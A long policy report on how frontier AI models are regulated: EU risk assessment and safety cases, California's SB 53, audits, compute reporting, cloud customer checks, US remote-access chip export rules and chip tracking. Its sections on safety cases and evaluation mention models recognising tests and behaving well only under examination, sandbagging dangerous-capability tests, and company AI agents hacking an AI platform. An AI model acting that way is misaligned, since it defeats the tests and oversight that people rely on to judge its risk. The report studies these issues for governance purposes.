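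The Code mostly avoids having to judge the risk of a model that does not exist yet, because it fixes the procedure early and leaves the measurements until there is something to measure. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators require some precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided that the company can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. This approach works well for models on their way to market. It works less well for a model that a company uses internally for months, because the Code requires the full assessment only before release. Until then, protection depends on the quick tests and the rules on securing unreleased weights.

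### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must have particular safeguards in place. The Code calls these levels "systemic risk tiers". Each tier must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, although the developer may add other measures. The developer must also define at least one tier the model has not reached, so that the developer always has a plan for the next one.

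*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation SaferAI, describes a mechanism that pairs a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a set value too. To use invented figures, the imagined company might decide that if the model solves 60% of the problems in a test of laboratory troubleshooting, its filters must block 99.9% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If the model scores 65% and the filters block only 98%, the company has to improve the filters before it goes ahead.

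The model's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute plays no part in that decision. Another model trained with the same compute but with little ability in biology would not need the filters. Once a company's use of compute has triggered an examination, what it must do depends on the evaluation results. The arrangement therefore relies on good evaluations and sensible capability thresholds.

Companies choose the levels themselves and rarely express them in numbers. Under the Code, a company has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria adapted from such industries to score the frameworks that twelve companies published after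 the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scoring criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study. The study dates from December 2025, before California's law took effect and before the Commission could enforce the EU rules, so some companies may have improved their frameworks since.

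Developers can reasonably object to demands for numerical risk limits, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, as aviation engineers can from decades of accident records. A limit of, say, one chance in 100,000 a year would be a guess, even though it would look like a measurement. Stelling and colleagues would also accept a limit stated in words, if somebody could tell whether the company had met it. They argue that an explicit limit makes it obvious when a company later relaxes its standards, and they found revisions that had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its commitments.

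### The full assessment before release

The company must now identify the model's risks, including four that every assessment has to cover: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society, and write scenarios showing how each risk might lead to harm. Companies probably do this open-ended search less well in practice. Most of those that Stelling and colleagues studied scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

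The company then analyses each risk by reviewing incident records and research, testing the model, working out the steps by which harm could occur, and estimating its likelihood and severity. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities, a task known as elicitation, at least as well as people who might misuse it could. They may need to give the model tools and extra inference compute so that the assessment covers abilities that the amount of training compute doesn't reflect. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the released version refuses to discuss a toxin, the safeguard worked on that occasion, but the test doesn't show what a thief could do after stealing the weights and removing the safeguard.

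Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than an earlier model the company can treat as safe. An earlier model that never went through this assessment can qualify if it was already on the market when the Code came out and there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception shouldn't help the imagined company if its new model is more capable than anything it has released before. The second is for a company that searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. It may proceed, but it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

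The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of a proper search for evaluators. Doing one after the other takes eight weeks, so the company has to start looking for evaluators well before training ends. Outsiders can rarely tell how much time evaluators actually get. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms few people see, and that companies have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

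GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risks. The AI Office could therefore receive competent reports on two similar models and still not know which was more dangerous. Developers' evaluations have also focused on the ordinary public product and covered trusted access programmes less consistently. These programmes can give selected customers a model with a different risk profile.

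The company then compares each risk, and the overall risk, with the criteria it set months earlier. It has to include a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards include security that must protect the model's weights from insiders and from outside attackers with about ten experienced professionals, several months and €1 million. The company has to plan for state hackers only if it expects to face them.

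### The Model Report and safety cases

By the day of release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what could later undermine that judgement. The report also contains the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver most of this up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report with its main reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

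A company can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the first customers may start using it before the AI Office has read the report. After release, the Commission can test the model itself and restrict access to it, powers it has had since August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff for the work. Although they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, they wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

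The core of a Model Report resembles a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. They distinguish three kinds of argument: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that it is unlikely to try (alignment). The imagined model has passed the threshold for laboratory troubleshooting, so the company cannot rely on a simple inability argument for biological weapons. It has to show that its filters and monitoring work, which is harder because it must anticipate what determined attackers will try. For sabotage by the model itself, the company may also need an alignment argument.

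Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how far informed assessors can disagree about such arguments. In early 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and later a revised one. METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but disputed the strength of the reasoning in several places. It disagreed most about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning the chance that the tests would detect a misaligned model.

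Sensitivity matters because a clean result from a poor test is worth very little. If p is the chance before testing that the model is misaligned, and s is the sensitivity of the tests, the chance that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

provided that the tests never raise a false alarm. Suppose p is 10%. Tests that catch nine misaligned models in ten reduce it to about 1%. Tests that catch only three in ten reduce it to about 7%, which is hardly any progress.

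A test is less sensitive, possibly much less, if the model can recognise it, because the model can then behave well under examination and differently in use. A model can also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires testers to minimise both problems with state-of-the-art techniques, but doesn't explain how to tell whether they have succeeded. There are signs that this is becoming more difficult. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

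The other disagreement concerned Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this, though that doesn't mean the risk was high. A regulator who had seen only Anthropic's report would have had less reason to question the argument, and METR could challenge it only because Anthropic had chosen to share non-public material.

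### After release

The company now has to monitor how people use the model, through sources such as user feedback, reports of misuse and searches of public forums. It must also give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Normally it can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months while the model remains one of its most capable, unless the model's abilities have not changed or the company will release a better one in less than a month. Further post-training, new tools or more inference compute can require an earlier update. If the company plans such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the changed model.

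Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The company must report major disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. These rules may not cover every important incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report a 2026 incident in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that similar future incidents may fall outside the Act.

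The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The second question is more useful because the answers should show whether the companies revise their assessments when events contradict them.

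### What California requires instead

The same company also has to comply with *California SB 53* (2025). It could use most of the same tests but would report them differently.

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | Published online, with redactions for secrets and security |
| Risks | Four compulsory risks and any others the company identifies | Catastrophic harm through weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattacks, or loss of control |
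| Deciding what is acceptable | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification | Company describes its own thresholds and how it applies them |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Company describes how it uses them |
| Report on the model | Full report to the AI Office by release, or shortly after | Public summary by release |
| Internal use | Covered, but full assessment required only before release | Summary of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
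| Incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A risk limit needs a measure of probability as well as severity, but SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to stop.

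The company's framework and transparency report are public, while the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries about internal use and the reports of incidents. No official has to approve the assessment before release. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so it demands less of a company whose framework commits to less. It also forbids materially false statements about the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and that many commitments are too vague to tell whether a company has kept them.

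A clear advantage of California's approach is that outsiders can read and compare the frameworks, whereas under the EU Code a company publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. But the EU's AI Office, unlike the public, can ask for the underlying evidence.

### Third-party audits

In both systems the company designs most of the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether it has passed. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups and several researchers, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results itself. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when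 to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal such choices without dictating them. The complaint is slightly overstated for companies that have signed the Code, since they must keep track of key decisions and explain them if the AI Office asks. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the public doesn't see these explanations.

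Developers have to do much of the risk assessment themselves, because they know the model best and control the chips needed to test it. To check their work, Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts with secure access to non-public information verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They might need access to the model's internals and training process, the company's records of governance and compute allocation, and its staff. Their conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major update.

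The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks. Auditors at AAL-3 would assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

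In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The survey asked about safety assessments by auditors with appropriate access to the model. These are much easier than proving that a company has not deceived its auditors, so the results are consistent with the caution about the higher levels.

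Companies have already accepted some outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This is encouraging because the EU's assessment is least thorough on internal use. But participation was voluntary, and companies' willingness to be scrutinised can vary. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that when Anthropic published a further risk report in August 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had not used its power to request an external review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that no standardised external audits of companies' frameworks existed.

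If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose customers. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people moving between auditing and industry, and prevent companies from shopping for a lenient firm. They also want an accreditation programme and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the market growing, though their safeguards would restrict that market as well as expand it.

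The EU is exploring how to bring evaluators closer to developers. The AI Office has published a report on *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* and has used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on embedded evaluations. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. On-site inspectors could more easily see how a company tests its models and what it leaves out. For the imagined model, an AAL-1 auditor could repeat some tests and criticise the reasoning in the Model Report, but would probably have to take the company's word that the training run used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that there was no larger run elsewhere.

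## Reporting duties, customer checks and penalties in national law

A regulator who doubts a developer's figure for the computing power used in a training run can ask other companies. Unless the developer owns its data centres, a cloud company rented it the chips and billed it for every hour, and another company may have exported them. National laws put duties on cloud companies and exporters as well as on developers, though these duties developed separately and for different reasons.

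### Who has to tell the state what

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | EU AI Act |
| Developer | Summaries of the risks of internal use, and serious incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |
| Developer | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations | US government | Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 |
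| Cloud company | Very large clusters, and the identity of foreign customers | US government | Same order |
| Data centre operator outside the US | Licence application before giving "significant" compute to companies based in China and other listed countries | US Commerce Department | Rule of November 2026 |
| Exporter | Buyer, destination and use of the chips, in a licence application; monthly reports on some sales that need no licence | US Commerce Department | Export controls |

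Developers supply their compute figures themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them.

Cloud bills would be the easiest check to add. The cloud company knows two inputs to the hardware formula for training compute exactly, the number of chips and the running time, and can look up a third, the chips' peak speed. It knows only roughly what share of that peak the chips reached, but the share cannot exceed 100%, so the bill sets an upper limit on the compute used. One H100 at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at 8-bit. A developer that has rented a million H100-hours has therefore used at most 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cannot have crossed the EU threshold. With 26 million hours, it could have used up to 1.9 × 10²⁶, and a regulator who saw the bill would know to ask whether it had crossed the threshold.

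Cloud companies already collect most of the data needed for such reporting. Ansari lists hardware configuration, chip-hours, networking and power draw, which providers record for billing and fraud detection. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, and according to Ansari they rated the use of these records "highly feasible". Ansari also says Biden's order showed that governments can administer such reporting, although nobody tested whether companies with a reason to cheat would report accurately and completely.

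Checking a developer's reported computing power against cloud bills does not work for companies such as Google and Meta, which regulators most need to check. They train models in their own data centres, so they would be confirming their own figures. A cloud provider also sees only the computing done on its own machines. Bills are therefore good evidence about a developer that rents everything from one provider, but much weaker evidence about others.

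### Checking a customer

Banks have to check who their customers are before moving large sums for them. A similar duty for cloud companies, usually called "know your customer", would cover only customers who rent a lot of compute.

The provider first establishes the customer's legal name, where it is registered and who runs it. It then traces the shareholdings upwards to find the ultimate owner, a parent that nobody else controls, because a company registered in Singapore last month may belong to one that could not legally have bought the chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites reports that actors linked to China have obtained cloud computing by hiding behind intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions.

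The provider next needs to establish how much compute the customer is using. Egan and Heim, as summarised by Ansari, propose that the provider keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of full speed, so the provider might examine a customer's use more closely at 3.5 million. The provider already counts these hours for billing and does not need access to the customer's data or code.

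The customer also states what it wants the chips for. This is the least reliable part of the check, because the customer can lie and a provider that respects its customers' privacy has little to compare the statement with. Technical methods can sometimes distinguish training from other workloads, but they work best when the customer isn't trying to disguise what it is running.

Finally, the provider has to act on what it has learned, such as by reporting the customer, applying for a licence or refusing the order. Cloud companies have an advantage over exporters at this stage because they can cut off a customer at once, while an exporter cannot easily recover a chip shipped to the wrong buyer.

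The procedure assumes that one provider sees the whole job. A customer turned away by one company can go to another, and a customer with a large job can divide it among several providers or accounts so that each rental looks unremarkable. Some members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo reasoned that if a customer can split a workload across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold has to be about a tenth of the size of the run the government cares about. A government worried about runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to watch rentals large enough for 10²⁴ FLOP, and most of the additional customers would be innocent.

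Lower thresholds would not be enough either, since somebody would have to recognise that the separate rentals belong together. Tang and Tran expect this to require more detailed data on how customers use the cloud, and in some cases comparisons across accounts. Most of the people affected would be academics, start-ups and ordinary businesses. Other members of the group replied that typical research uses orders of magnitude less compute than a frontier training run, so a well-chosen threshold could still exempt nearly everyone. That seems right for a threshold around 10²⁴ FLOP, since that much compute costs well over a million dollars to rent, but the argument weakens as the threshold falls.

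Banks partly counter the same trick by reporting suspicious transactions to a government office, which can see patterns that no single bank could. None of the laws in the table creates an equivalent for chip-hours. Without one, even honest and careful providers will each mistake a large customer for a small one.

### How renting escaped the export controls

For years, US export controls did not cover renting computing power at all, which was a more basic problem than divided orders. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it took the same view in 2014. Once the chip controls of October 2022 took effect, those opinions meant that a company in Shanghai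 could not buy an H100 but could rent access to thousands of them in Malaysia.

Several US attempts to control foreign access to computing power have had little effect so far. The duty to identify foreign customers under Biden's executive order lapsed with the order. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The House of Representatives then passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to cloud computing. In February 2026, Tang and Tran described the bill as still before Congress.

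Customer checks entered the law as conditions on individual sales. In January 2026 Commerce agreed to consider licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the best. The conditions, printed in the Federal Register, require the final recipient to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. They also cap shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Tang and Tran add that the licences require disclosure of prospective remote users. They doubt that anyone can audit these disclosures once the chips are in China, where owners can move hardware after it arrives and shell companies can conceal who benefits.

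### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public comments afterwards. It uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout because a presidential order has changed the government's vocabulary.

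Under the first part of the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very probable, and a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not finding out.

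Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold therefore works out at about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

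This is a limit on speed, so it doesn't by itself restrict the size of a training run. Running at 40% of their peak, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese company that stays below the limit at one data centre would need about that long to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold. Biden's order applied to clusters about 130 times faster, but it asked American companies for a report, while the new rule is meant to deny computing power to a rival.

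The second part adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need an export licence, whoever the end customer is. Commerce considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in an affected country is not a restricted AI chip. This shifts some of the checking to the few firms that every designer has to use.

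#### A cloud order under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre full of H100s in Johor. A customer registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 of them for a year to train a language model.

The identity check confirms that the customer is a real Singaporean company with an office and a bank account. Under the old rules the operator could have stopped there. Now it has to trace the ownership, and it finds that the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. It then calculates the total compute, which is above the threshold at 15.8 million (1,000 chips at 15,800 each). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people, but not the customer's stated use, training language models.

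The operator therefore needs a licence before it can accept the order. The chips arrived in Johor legally two years ago for another purpose, but the rule also covers later changes of use. Commerce will decide on licences case by case. If the customer had already been renting the chips before the rule came out, the operator would have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

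Small changes to the order would change the result. If the parent company were in Munich, the operator could go ahead. It could also go ahead with an order for 700 chips, which come to about 11 million, provided it had no other Chinese customers to count. If the 1,000 chips were split between Johor and a second site in Thailand, the operator would have to add them together where the sites are "linked", meaning networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster says companies may want to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up in particular.

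If the operator had to buy new chips for this customer, the seller would need a licence both because of the customer and because of the destination, since Malaysia is one of the five added countries. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia would need a licence only because of the customer.

The example also shows where the rule is weak. The count is per data centre or linked group of data centres rather than per customer, so no single operator can add up what the Shenzhen company rents from unconnected firms. The exemption for recommender systems depends on stated use, which is the hardest thing to check, because the same chips can run a shop's recommendations and train a language model. The rule also works through exports, so it is aimed at data centres abroad. Tang and Tran's working group thought that attaching conditions to exported chips was "quite doable" but found it legally harder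 to cover foreign customers of data centres inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act is supposed to settle that case.

Even so, the limit of 760 H100s is low enough to matter. A Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model on rented American chips must now either get a licence or rent from many providers that fail to check their customers.

### What a breach costs

The maximum penalties in the laws themselves differ enormously.

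| Regime | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Demand documents, test the model, order changes, restrict or recall it |
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | None for withdrawing a model |
| US export controls, civil | Commerce Department | $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher | Ban a company from dealing in American exports |
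| US export controls, criminal | Justice Department | $1 million per violation | Up to 20 years in prison |

The company in the last section trained its model on 50,000 H100s for nearly four months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that cluster costs $100,000 an hour to run, so California's maximum fine of $1 million equals the cost of ten hours of training. If the company has a turnover of €10 billion, the EU could fine it €300 million. California can multiply its fine by the number of violations, and a company preparing to sell shares may fear a public finding that it lied about safety more than the fine itself. But $1 million is still small compared with what a company could gain by concealing something really valuable.

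Under European law, the Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, or for refusing access to the model. A false self-reported compute figure is therefore an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless, but falsehoods are difficult to detect.

The maximum civil fine for an illegal export rises with the value of the sale. If 1,000 H100s cost $30,000 each, the fine for selling them illegally could reach $60 million, twice the value of the chips. A Malaysian operator with no American staff or assets might never pay, and for such companies the more convincing threat is losing access to the next generation of chips. The Bureau lists temporary export bans and a place on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations, among the possible consequences. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face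 import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system. These threats carry weight as long as the best chips are American, and they will weaken as China makes more good chips of its own.

### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The most drastic enforcement action so far did not involve a compute threshold. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its third section, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, tells the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and then a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as covered. Developers of covered models would give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had provided for 90 days, according to the LessWrong discussion *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

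Under the order, all this is explicitly voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so in principle Americans could have kept using the models. But a company that sells to anyone with a credit card can't easily tell which customers are foreign, and Anthropic had never had to build a check for this. That is presumably why it withdrew the models for everyone. Anthropic restored them on 1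 July.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether participating developers could share their models with other governments, which would matter to the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the framework was finished in early August and calls it "voluntary" in name only.

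Critics with quite different politics agree on this point. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary approval system, and by the end of June considered the prediction correct (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release but calls this version arbitrary and after the fact. It also suspects that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. This is a guess, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the government has published no standard for judging the decision.

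The NYU centre considers the benchmark a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, since it would measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But a secret benchmark is of limited use as law, because developers can't plan for a test they aren't allowed to see.

Still, the events of June showed that the American government can get a frontier model off the market within days, without a new statute and without knowing how much compute anyone used. Doing so again may be legally harder. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule also removed the export classification for model weights, so a future ban could not use that classification as its legal basis.

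### Who does the enforcing

The November rule gives a fairly small agency much more work. Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security $191 million for fiscal 2024 to control exports of everything from machine tools to encryption. A cluster of 10,000 H100s costs more than that. The Bureau must now also process licences for data centres anywhere in the world, review every advanced chip sale to five more countries unless the recipient is American-owned, and judge whether foreign data-centre operators have checked thoroughly enough who owns their tenants.

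Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan's article quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement before. Johnson reports that Commerce issued the 132-page rule without prior notice or comment. The people who must enforce the rule may therefore have had little chance to point out unworkable provisions.

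Companies may also struggle to comply. The rule depends on them making thousands of decisions about who their customers really are, but a summary of Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers. Commerce may therefore believe that some operators broke the law before the rule existed.

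The Bureau wins cases, though they take years. In July 2025 the design-software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university, which it had stopped making in 2021. Cadence had sold a product to a blacklisted buyer, and the evidence was in its own records. A case about remote access would have to prove what a data centre operator knew about its customer's parent company, and probably how much compute the customer used. The best-known current suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company still under investigation, which American officials think may have passed Nvidia chips to China.

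As far as is publicly known, Europe's AI Office has not gone further than requesting information, which is a reasonable way for a new regulator to begin. Even with the 100 safety staff that the Code's drafters wanted, it would struggle to recalculate the computing power used in a training run from a developer's logs while also reading the risk assessments.

Johnson has reported that California is already suing OpenAI over hacking by the company's AI agents in the summer of 2026. A state can bring such a suit under older laws as well as SB 53, and the hacking gave California an obvious event to start from. When a company quietly leaves a training run out of its reports, the attorney general has nothing similar to start from unless an employee discloses it or somebody compares the reports with the company's chips.

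## Tracking where AI chips are

To check a company's reports against its chips, a government has to know where the chips are. The United States largely loses track of them after the first sale abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way to know where chips went next. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were, regretfully, smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up.

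A chip registry would list who is supposed to have each chip and at what address. Location verification would test whether the chip is really there. The registry alone would contain only unverified declarations, and the location tests need its recorded addresses for comparison.

### From the factory to the data centre

A registry's design is fairly simple. Each chip gets a permanent identity number at the factory, and whoever holds the chip updates its entry at each later stage.

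| Stage | Who updates the registry | What they enter | How the entry can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer, from factory records | Identity number, model and first buyer | The buyer is a front for another company |
| Assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server | Spare or returned chips go missing |
| Resale | Distributor or reseller | New owner, date and address | The seller names a false buyer, or reports no sale at all |
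| Installation | Data centre operator | Building, rack and end user | Staff move the servers afterwards |
| Repair and disposal | Operator or repair firm | Replacement or destruction | Somebody sells a "destroyed" chip |

A chip registry can list the wrong owner from the time a chip leaves the factory if the buyer is a front company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through such companies.

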